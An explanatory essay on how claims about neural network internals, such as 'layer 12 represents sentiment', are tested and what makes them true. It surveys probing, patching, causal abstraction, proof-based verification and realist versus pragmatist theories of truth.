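# Standards of Truth and Verification for Claims about Neural Network Internals

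## What claims about a network's internals say

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs by describing what happens inside them. Its practitioners claim, for example, that a language model "represents" the sentiment of a text, "computes" a sum, or "has" a deception feature. Developers want such claims so that they can check a model for dangerous computation as well as bad outputs. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would make such a claim true and how much evidence anyone should demand before accepting it.

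A claim such as "layer 12 of this model represents the sentiment of the text" can mean at least four different things. A researcher can have excellent evidence for one of them and none for another.

### The tools

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation, so "layer 12" in the example refers to hundreds or thousands of numbers per token. Each list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, which is why researchers talk about directions in that space.

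A feature is a direction or subspace of activation space that researchers take to stand for something. Suppose a direction *v*, of length 1, stands for positive sentiment. Its dot product with an activation *a* gives a score, *v·a*, which should be high for glowing reviews and low for hostile ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for the property of the text, in this case positive sentiment. Philosophers call the direction or subspace the vehicle and the property it stands for the content. Here "feature" always means the vehicle.

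A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which computes *w·a + b* and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the text is positive. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on labelled texts, without changing the network, and then tests the probe on held-out texts.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran a real search of this kind in GPT-2 and Pythia, two model families that are small by present standards. They obtained one of their directions from just thirty positive and thirty negative English adjectives. The words that scored highest and lowest on it were still recognisably emotional in other material, including the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

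The next tools intervene in the network while it runs. Ablation removes one part and leaves the rest in place. To ablate a single direction, we can replace *a* with *a − (v·a)v*, which sets the sentiment score to zero. Tigges and colleagues took review sentences that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and ablated the sentiment direction at every token and every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

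Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another. For example, a researcher might run the model on "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. A narrower version copies only the sentiment score, replacing *a* with *a + (v·b − v·a)v*, where *b* is the activation from the other run. On 460 pairs of phrases from real reviews, this swap at a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed the model's sentiment classification 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% when *v* was a random direction.

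Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activation *a*, giving *a + αv*. Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The model's continuations grew steadily more negative and stayed readable. They were wary of this result because steering can push activations to values that ordinary text never produces.

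All of these begin with a concept and search for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with the activations. An SAE is a second model that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, with a penalty for heavy use of the dictionary. A researcher then inspects the texts on which an entry is active. If they are mostly enthusiastic reviews, she labels the entry "positive sentiment".

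A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. Tigges and colleagues proposed a circuit for a simple review-completion task in GPT-2 small, made up of nine attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In their account, some heads read the emotionally loaded words and write a summary onto the later word "movie", and others read from both those words and "movie" to produce the verdict.

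### Four readings of one sentence

There is a way of hearing the example on which it is hardly worth testing. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that machine-learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". In that thin sense layer 12 represents the text because it is layer 12. The readings that people argue about claim more:

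1. **Decoding.** A probe can read the sentiment of the text off the layer-12 activations.
2. **Influence.** Changing those activations changes what the model puts out.
3. **Use.** The model uses those activations as a stand-in for sentiment.
4. **Uniqueness.** Layer 12 is the only place, or holds the only mechanism, by which sentiment affects the output.

Raw text already contains its own sentiment, and processing cannot add information about the text. A powerful enough decoder can therefore decode sentiment from the input itself, before the network has done anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further work. A linear probe tests the more interesting claim that the information is in an easy format, but that claim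 depends on an assumption about what later layers can easily read.

A later reading also need not include the one before it. For example, adding a direction to a model's activations could shift the tone of its output even though the activations hardly vary along that direction on ordinary text. The direction would then influence tone without allowing tone to be decoded from the activations along it.

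The use reading is what most people mean by "represents", but it is the hardest to pin down. Harding proposes three criteria for it: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Without the third criterion, a state would represent whatever it happened to correlate with, and misrepresentation could not explain the model's mistakes. For example, if the model calls a sarcastic review favourable, one possible reason is that layer 12 took on the value it normally has for praise, and later layers used that value.

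*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third criterion, arguing that the possibility of misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so does not help diagnose whether a state is a representation. This disagreement makes little difference to an ordinary sentiment experiment. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

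### The evidence each reading needs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association are about whether two things vary together. Questions of intervention are about what happens to one when somebody changes the other. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that has already occurred could have gone differently, such as whether the output for a particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to network internals and judge that about half of the published claims they annotated can be read as claiming more than their evidence supports.

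Claims about decoding are the weakest kind. Joshi and colleagues imagine a probe that predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy on fresh texts. This result would support the claim that "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not that "the model represents sentiment at layer 12", because the network might not use the information, which could be a by-product of something else it is doing. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists have found information in brains that can be decoded but has no causal effect.

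To show that an internal state influences a model's behavior, a researcher has to intervene on that state. The ablation and patching results above come from such interventions, so they can support claims of influence. In Pearl's notation, the researcher compares *p(y)*, the model's normal behavior, with *p(y | do(h := h′))*, its behavior when someone sets the internal state *h* to a value *h′*. The conclusion holds for the prompts and interventions that the researcher tried, but it may not hold for other texts.

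The use reading also requires interventions, but interventions alone do not determine what the activations represent. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the frog. Scientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents prey or small dark moving things. Similarly, the sentiment direction might track the sentiment of the text or only the presence of nice words. Patching on simple template reviews cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nice words and favourable opinions always occur together in such reviews.

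Cases where the candidate interpretations predict different scores help to decide between them. Tigges and colleagues looked at 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", where a negative word serves a positive statement. Between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small, the sentiment score of the negated word changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they had fitted the direction. This counts against the nice-words hypothesis. But they only observed the scores, which does not show that the later layers act on the corrected value. Patching the score in negated sentences would test both this and the nice-words hypothesis. Causal abstraction is a more systematic approach, in which researchers write down a simple algorithm with a variable for sentiment and check that interventions on the variable and on the activations have matching effects.

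Claims about a network's internals most often go beyond the experimental evidence when they assert uniqueness. Uniqueness involves two ideas that need different evidence. The first is necessity, the counterfactual claim that without this state, the model would not have given this answer to this text. For raw activations, this is largely easy to test, because a researcher can rerun the network on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed. Necessity is harder to establish for sentiment, because the claim concerns what the model would have written if it had taken the text to be hostile and everything else had stayed the same. Somebody has to specify what "everything else" covers, such as the topic, the formality or the reviewer's apparent age, and Joshi and colleagues hold that standard patching does not supply that specification.

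The other idea is that no alternative route exists, and no rung of the ladder establishes this. Finding a circuit whose alteration reverses the verdict shows only that at least one such circuit exists. To show that it is the only one, a researcher has to define what would count as a different circuit and then rule out the alternatives.

The sentiment experiments give reason for caution. When Tigges and colleagues patched their nine-head circuit at the adjective and the verb, the verdict reversed in 58.3% of cases if they patched only along the sentiment direction, and in 97% if they patched along all directions. So the direction explains much of what the circuit does but leaves a good deal unexplained. The information is also spread across tokens. In Pythia-2.8b, ablating the direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Tigges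 and colleagues suspected that they had missed some of the circuitry. They also mentioned that other components can take over the work of an ablated one, which makes it look less important than it normally is.

### Why access to every weight does not settle the matter

This caution applies to neural networks as well as brains, even though networks can be measured far more completely. A network's owner has every weight (the numbers that training adjusted) and can compute every activation for any text. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain.

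No one wrote the network's weights with a meaning in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers design the training process, and the network learns the rest. The result resembles a program without variable names or comments. One of the paper's examples is a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers had access to every number in the network from the start, but they worked out the method only after the network had learned it.

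Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so reading the network one unit at a time does not get around this. Sharkey and colleagues therefore divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. The weights do not determine how to do any of these steps. Joshi and colleagues explain why for learned dictionaries. If a dictionary only has to give an accurate reconstruction, one can mix its coordinates in any reversible way, undo the mixing during reconstruction, and get an equally good result in which each coordinate stands for something else. A penalty on using many entries narrows the choice, but several quite different dictionaries can still score about equally well.

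The label given to a direction also needs justification. If the favourable reviews in a data set are mostly of comedies, the same direction fits "positive sentiment" and "comedy", and further study of that data set will not separate them. Separating them requires texts in which one varies without the other. These texts help only if we already have some idea of what makes a direction stand for sentiment: the inputs that activate it, the outputs it causes, or the function for which training preserved it. Williams and colleagues identify this as the old philosophical problem of what fixes the content of a representation, and the weights alone do not settle it.

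### Truth and justification

What makes "layer 12 represents sentiment" true is a separate question from what justifies a person in accepting it. A researcher who concludes from a probe alone that the model uses the sentiment direction may be right, but only by luck. Another may run every available test, find that the claim passes, and reasonably accept it even though it is false.

Better experiments mainly help answer the second question. Answering the first requires an account of what would make the claim true, and Harding observes that even a sceptic needs one. Models may have no internal representations of linguistic properties, in which case every explanation that appeals to them is mistaken, but a sceptic cannot argue for this without saying what the models lack.

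Three theories of truth give general answers to the first question, but none fully settles the second. For example, someone who thinks truth is a match with the facts may still treat practical success as good evidence of that match.

According to the correspondence theory, a claim is true when it matches the facts, regardless of what anyone believes about them or hopes to do with them. The claim that layer 12 represents the sentiment of the text is true if the relation we call "representing" holds between layer 12 and that sentiment.

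The pragmatist theory, which Joshi and colleagues associate with William James and John Dewey, ties a claim's truth to how well it works in inquiry and action. By this standard, the sentiment claim is true if people who rely on it to predict, correct or steer the model keep succeeding.

According to the coherence theory, a claim is true when it fits into a system of beliefs that support one another. For the sentiment claim, that system would include beliefs about the results of other probes and interventions, how training works and what sentiment is.

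## The realist view: a true claim matches the network's causal structure

Realists about network internals apply the correspondence theory of truth. A trained network has a definite causal structure, which determines how its output would change if somebody changed any of its activations. On this view, a claim about the internals is true if it describes that structure correctly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a strong version of this view. They hold that networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, and that researchers can extract them.

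### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue from the fact that networks generalise. Memorised answers do not help with unseen questions, so a network that answers such questions well must have picked up regularities in its training data. They equate such structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, but nothing shorter can replace a table of random numbers. They conclude that a network that generalises contains structure, in the form of computations over learned representations, and that this structure explains its outputs. They call the idealised description of this structure the network's "ur-explanation".

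If every such network has an ur-explanation, faithfulness has a clear meaning. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of data, to the extent that the values it assigns to each layer closely match that layer's activations. For example, if a network adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, an explanation based on the formula *n(n + 1)/2* predicts every output correctly but misdescribes how the network computes it.

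The definition does not specify how close the match must be, and a complete record of the network's own calculation satisfies it perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss such records, each of which amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a certain output for a certain input. They do not think these proofs are usually good explanations, because the proofs are long and teach us very little. A good explanation must also compress the calculation into something a person can follow, and how far to compress it depends on the purpose. Someone who has to guarantee the behaviour of a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to slightly adjust a model's tone. A realist can accept that the purpose determines how much detail is needed, because whether the details are right still depends on the network.

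It follows that humans might be unable to understand a true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "alien concepts", which a network relies on but no human could understand even with good teaching. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in such a network's behaviour. They don't argue for it, although they think the whole field depends on some version of it.

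They also set four conditions on a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as the tools a chatbot can call. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails this condition because there is no aether. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it describes step by step how the parts produce the result. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" fails here because it gives no steps, although it mentions only real things. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experimental result would count against it.

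### The no-miracles argument

The ontic condition is the awkward one. That a particular direction is a variable in the network's computation is a hypothesis, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that there may be no direct test for it. They therefore turn to an argument from the philosophy of science associated with Hilary Putnam. They apply it three times:

1. **To science.** Our best theories make accurate predictions about things nobody had observed before. That would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. An account without miracles is preferable, so these theories are probably close to the truth and the things they posit, such as electrons, probably exist.
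2. **To a trained network.** The network now takes the place of the theory, since it too condenses past data and predicts new data. Its success would be a miracle if its representations and computations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things and regularities in the world that produced the data.
3. **To a researcher's explanation of the network.** Suppose the explanation predicts the activations at each layer very well, and that those activations behave as representations when researchers intervene on them. It would again be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong, so it probably comes close to the ur-explanation.

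The application to trained networks is the weaker of the two new applications. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a bag of faulty heuristics, and such a network can still score well on a great deal of new data. Good performance therefore shows that the network has learned something, but not that its internal variables correspond to the things we would name.

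Predicting every layer is a much harder test for an explanation, and few published explanations have passed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the explanation of modular addition by Fourier transforms as a possible example. They report that other explanations do less well layer by layer, and that substituting them for part of the model's computation noticeably changes its performance. They see formal hypothesis tests of proposed circuits as a way to gather the evidence, but add that the significance levels in use may be much too weak.

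The standard objection to the no-miracles argument comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who pointed out in 1981 that scientists had dropped many theories that were successful for a time. One of the best examples is the theory of the aether, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi use as an example of something unreal. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel described light as waves in an aether. His theory made the seemingly absurd prediction that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a small disc's shadow, and experimenters then found the spot. According to the objection, since this success did not show that the aether was real, similar success would not show that a sentiment feature is real.

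Realists usually reply that we should believe only in the parts of a theory that produced its success. John Worrall argued in 1989 that Fresnel's equations survived in the later electromagnetic theory of light, although the aether did not. In a network, the pattern of causes and effects plays the role of the equations. If an explanation in terms of sentiment correctly predicts the results of patching, we have reason to believe that the network contains a variable with those inputs and effects, but the label "sentiment" might still be wrong, as the aether was. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it has a drawback.

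 It is much easier to tell which parts of a theory did the work after a better theory has replaced it.

Another objection is that an explanation can pass the tests and still probably be false if true explanations are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the explanations researchers try is roughly true, that every true one passes the tests, and that 5% of the false ones pass by luck. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 true explanations and 495 false ones pass, so a passing explanation has only a 17% chance of being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this base rate fallacy by taking into account how often theories in the same field succeed. In interpretability, this rate is hard to estimate and may be low, because the field is young and researchers can generate and test candidate circuits automatically.

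Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique. The no-miracles argument does not support this, because even if one explanation succeeds, another could succeed equally well, and researchers have found small networks that several algorithms fit.

### Causal abstraction

To test an explanation, a researcher must compare an algorithm with three or four variables to a network with thousands of activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to do this by treating both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. The variables are the activations of single neurons in the network, *L*, and quantities such as "the sum of the first two numbers" in the algorithm, *H*.

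An alignment between the two models assigns each variable *X* of the algorithm a group of neurons, Π*X*, and no neuron may belong to two groups. Neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group. The alignment also includes a map, π*X*, from each group's activations to the values of *X*. Many patterns of activation may correspond to one value, and some may correspond to none.

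The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In one, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its activations into the algorithm's terms. In the other, we translate the intervention first, perform it on the algorithm, and let the algorithm run. In symbols:

τ(Solve(*L* under *i*)) = Solve(*H* under ω(*i*))

Here *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) is its translation. "Solve" gives the values of all the variables once the model has run, and τ applies the maps π to all these values at once.

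If we set neurons to arbitrary numbers, the result may not correspond to any value in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues therefore use interchange interventions, which use only activations that the network produces. This is activation patching, with the algorithm used to predict the result. The researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces the activations of one group of neurons with those from a run on a source input. She then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

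The researcher constructs the map π in the same way. She runs the network and the algorithm on the same input and pairs the group's activations with the value of *X* in the algorithm. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of *X*, no consistent map exists, and the algorithm does not abstract the network under that alignment.

Features are often directions that span many neurons. In that case the researcher rotates the coordinates so that the direction becomes a single axis, makes the swap along that axis, and rotates back. Swapping only the sentiment score in Pythia was an example of this. When researchers don't know the right rotation, they use a method called distributed alignment search to learn one by training.

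### An example with three numbers

Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs *a + b + c*. We suspect that it first computes *a + b* at a certain site and adds *c* afterwards. We take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. Left alone, the network outputs 6 for the base and 16 for the source. We now run it on the base with the site's activations from the source. The output depends on what the site holds:

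| What the site holds | Value from the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| *a + b* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b + c* | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| *a* alone | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *a + b + c* | 16 | 16 |
| nothing that affects the output | none | 6 |

An output of 12 supports our hypothesis and counts against the other four. But the choice of inputs matters. With (5, 6, 7) as the source, a site that holds *a + b* and a site that holds *b + c* both give 14 (11 + 3 and 1 + 13), so this pair of inputs cannot distinguish them.

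Even if the swaps give the predicted output for all pairs, the site may hold *a* and *b* as two separate numbers that a later layer adds. Each swap would produce the same output as if the site held their sum. Causal abstraction permits this because π may map many patterns of activation to one value. For example, it can map both "1 and 2" and "0 and 3" to 3. The algorithm that computes *a + b* and then adds *c* would still be a correct abstraction of the network, but the narrower claim that the network has already added the two numbers at this site would be false. We can test the narrower claim by checking whether the site has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 3).

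### What a score of 0.9 means

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the outputs agree. Write *N(b, s)* for the network's output on base *b* after a swap from source *s*, and *A(b, s)* for the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. If the researcher draws pairs from a distribution *P*, then:

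IIA = the expected value, over pairs (*b, s*) drawn from *P*, of 1[*N(b, s) = A(b, s)*]

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they do not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network at 100% and approximately abstracts it below that, to the degree the score indicates. A score of 100% establishes exact abstraction only if the researcher has tested all the relevant swaps.

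A score of 0.9 means that, given this alignment and this way of choosing pairs, the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of a swap for nine pairs in ten. It does not mean that the network runs the algorithm 90% of the time, or that the algorithm captures 90% of the mechanism. The failures might be scattered, or they might include every case in which *a + b* exceeds some number, in which case the network is doing something else for those inputs. The score is also estimated from a sample, and with 90 agreements in 100 pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.94.

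We also need to know how well a wrong hypothesis would have scored. If the three inputs are random digits from 0 to 9 and the site really holds *b + c*, the hypothesis *a + b* still predicts the right output for 6.7% of pairs, so a score of 0.9 is impressive. But if the network outputs only whether the total is odd or even, the same wrong hypothesis scores 50%. Pairs in which base and source are the same input also inflate a wrong hypothesis's score. As Geiger and colleagues note, a test made up entirely of such pairs measures only ordinary accuracy on the task.

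Geiger and colleagues treat interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as one measure of faithfulness among many. A researcher has to choose how to compare outputs, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results. An average suits someone who wants a generally good description of the network, but someone worried about rare dangerous behaviour might prefer the largest discrepancy. Geiger and colleagues accept that safety may call for perfect faithfulness on some inputs and much less on others.

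A researcher can test a causal claim about a small model exhaustively. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to solve a puzzle about two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base input and only the second matches in the source input. Both inputs give "false", but if we swap the source's result for its first pair into the base run, neither pair counts as matching and the output should become "true". The network does output "true" after this swap, and the researchers' code confirmed that it agrees with the algorithm on every allowed swap, including the 81³ (about 531,000) that use two sources.

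Researchers trained a network on the same puzzle and could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. A learned rotation then revealed variables that matched the algorithm. No one can check a language model on every possible text, because there are far too many.

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as testing hypotheses through resampling that should preserve behaviour. The researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that our site holds only *a + b*. We can run the network on (1, 2, 3) with the site's activations from (0, 3, 8), because the first two numbers of each input add up to 3. If the hypothesis is true, the output should stay at 6. If the site holds *b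 + c* instead, the output changes to 1 + 11 = 12.

Causal scrubbing is good at catching explanations that leave something out, but a vague explanation can pass it easily. If a hypothesis implies that every detail of the input matters everywhere, it permits no replacements, so the test can't refute it. A pass is informative only if the hypothesis treats many different inputs as equivalent.

### From causal role to representation and belief

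A researcher may show that a site carries a value and that the output depends on it, yet still hesitate to say that the site represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn Harding's three conditions for representation into tests. A probe tests whether the site carries information about a property of the input, and an ablation tests whether the model uses that information. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes the site's activation from an input that has the property and patches it into a run on an input that lacks it. This must make the model more likely to treat the second input as having the property.

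The test for misrepresentation measures whether a researcher can control the model's behaviour, not whether the model's internal state is correct. When she patches the activation for a glowing review into the run for a hostile one, the model may well treat the hostile review as favourable. This shows that she can make the model go wrong, but not that the state was supposed to track sentiment, which we need to know before we can call the state mistaken.

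Claims about belief require more again. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for them in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Imagine a direction on which a model's activations score high for "Paris is in France" and low for "Paris is in Spain". To count as the model's record of what it takes to be true, the direction should meet these standards:

- **Accuracy:** its scores are mostly right on subjects the model knows about.
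- **Coherence:** the scores fit together, so that a statement and its negation do not both score high.
- **Uniformity:** the same direction works for geography, arithmetic and any other subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on the scores when it produces its output.

Each standard excludes a different kind of direction that only seems to represent truth. A direction that tracks what most people say would pass an accuracy test made up of familiar facts, so the test must also include popular misconceptions. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth could fail when moved from plain statements to negated ones, which is a failure of coherence and uniformity. The use standard matters most to anyone who hopes to build a lie detector, because a model might contain accurate information about the truth without ever using it.

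### Facts outside the network

All these experiments take place inside the network, but some philosophers, called externalists, think that content depends partly on what lies outside. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there could be identical to a person on Earth, except for the water in her body, yet her word "water" would refer to a different liquid, because that is the liquid she and her community have dealt with.

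Suppose a shop trains one copy of the adding network on prices, a travel company trains another on the lengths of journeys, and the two end up with identical weights. The site holds the total price of the first two items in the shop's network and the total length of the first two legs of a trip in the travel company's. Every interchange intervention gives the same result in both networks, so we can't tell from any score, however high, which of the two quantities the site stands for.

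One can reply that both sites hold *a + b*, that this is all we need to explain the computation, and that prices and journeys are only our interpretation. This is a good reply for claims about computation, but it is less satisfying for a claim such as "this direction represents deception", which people make because they care about how the model relates to the world and to the people it talks to. A realist can accept externalism, since training history and use are also facts. But she must then include them among the facts that make such a claim true, so a match with the network's causal structure is no longer sufficient.

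Externalism is also a problem for the no-miracles argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi use partly to show that a network's representations refer to things in the world. If two properties always occur together in the data, a network predicts equally well whichever one its states refer to.

### Proofs and estimates

Interchange scores come from samples of inputs, but a mathematical proof could cover every possible input, which makes proof the strictest form of verification available. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy with a computer's help. They judged each proof by its length, meaning how much computation it takes to check, and by its tightness, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy.

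A proof about a network's accuracy can be either short or tight without any insight into the network. Running the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 that takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs. A guarantee of at least 0% accuracy takes no computation but is worthless. To be both short and tight, a proof has to exploit how the network works. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies across networks from 151 random starting points, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

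They also identified the main obstacle, which is that a trained network departs from any neat algorithm by many small errors with no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these add up until the guarantee is very weak.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works with what it calls mechanistic estimates, which do not have to be proofs. These are estimates of a network's properties, such as its accuracy, derived from the network's structure without running it on examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the organisation settled on a more concrete goal, to beat random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. One reason to want this is that a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples, but an analysis of the weights might reveal it.

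ARC's *AlgZoo* shows most clearly how hard this is. It is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), that do simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC takes an explanation of such a network to be a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. It judges the estimate by comparing its accuracy with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. ARC's stricter standard, for full understanding, is called surprise accounting. This adds up, in bits, the coincidences the explanation has to assume and any surprise that remains. A coincidence with a one-in-two chance counts as one bit. By this standard, we fully understand the network if the total is no greater than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training applied to produce it.

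The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and two inputs, and it goes wrong in about one in 13,000 cases. ARC divides the possible inputs into six regions, and the network follows a simple linear rule in each. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, and checking which of two coefficients is larger in four of the regions takes 4 more. In the other two regions the coefficients have to be equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, and checking this takes another 22 bits. Training plausibly put in the same total, 40 bits, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The error rate estimated from the analysis also closely matches the measured rate, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

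ARC thinks that it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It does not understand one with 432, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out what several of this network's neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, leaving out one position. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, and they could not match most of those 16 to anything in their design. A realist would therefore not count the hand-built algorithm as an explanation of the trained network, even though it solves the same task. ARC would regard an estimate for the trained network that merely equalled random sampling as a major breakthrough.

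Researchers have made more progress with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of untrained multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention heads, over random inputs. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method never runs the network, yet it is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide, both in theory and in practice. ARC describes this as an early step. The result shows that deduction from weights can be more accurate than sampling, but it does not explain any learned algorithm, since an untrained network has none.

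The programme rests on a conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, that whatever we can estimate by sampling, we can estimate at least as well by using the network's structure. The summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Eventually ARC wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. This goal is still far off, because a network with 432 parameters remains out of reach and language models have billions.

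## The pragmatist view: a true claim proves itself in use

Developers already act on claims about the internals of language models, though nobody can fully explain these models. They steer the models, monitor them with probes, and use the results in safety checks before release. Pragmatists start from this kind of use. They hold that we should understand what makes a claim true by looking at what happens when people test it and rely on it.

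### Peirce, James and Dewey

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) argued that our idea of a quality consists entirely of our idea of its effects. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances will not scratch it. By this rule, "layer 12 represents sentiment" means that certain things happen when someone probes, patches or ablates layer 12. Two researchers who expect all the same effects therefore agree about what the layer represents.

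Peirce then asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true rather than well supported. He answered that a true belief will survive all further inquiry. In 1878 he described truth as the opinion on which all investigators will inevitably agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that he later described it as the opinion science would approach if inquiry never ended. Truth in this later sense does not require anyone to reach agreement, and refusing to give up a belief does not make it true.

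Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. In 1878 he saw no real difference between a hard thing and a soft thing until someone tests them, but he later held that such a diamond is hard because it would have resisted scratching. A developer might likewise delete a model before anyone runs a probe on it. On Peirce's later view, layer 12 of that model represented sentiment if the tests would have shown that it did.

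William James (1842–1910), a psychologist and philosopher, compared true ideas to tools. He thought an idea was true to the extent that it leads us reliably from one part of our experience to another and saves us work. He wrote that truth "happens to an idea", meaning that events make the idea true as people verify it. He required the idea to work "in the long run and on the whole", but did not specify a length of time.

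John Dewey (1859–1952) eventually avoided the word "true" and wrote instead about "warranted assertibility", which a claim has once a controlled inquiry settles in its favour. Until then the claim is a working hypothesis, neither true nor false. Dewey still spoke of correspondence, but he meant the way a key fits a lock or a solution meets the requirements of a problem.

The same claim can be true under one of these versions and not under another. Suppose an engineer at a company that sorts film reviews proposes that layer 12 of its language model represents sentiment. Suppose also that a long enough investigation would turn up reviews such as "It left me miserable for a week, and you must see it", and would show that layer 12 tracks whether the writer recommends the film, not how the writer feels about it.

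| Stage | Peirce | James | Dewey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested or used the claim | false | not yet true | neither true nor false |
| The company sorts reviews with it successfully, without controlled tests | false | true so far | neither true nor false |
| It passes the best tests available | false | true so far | true |

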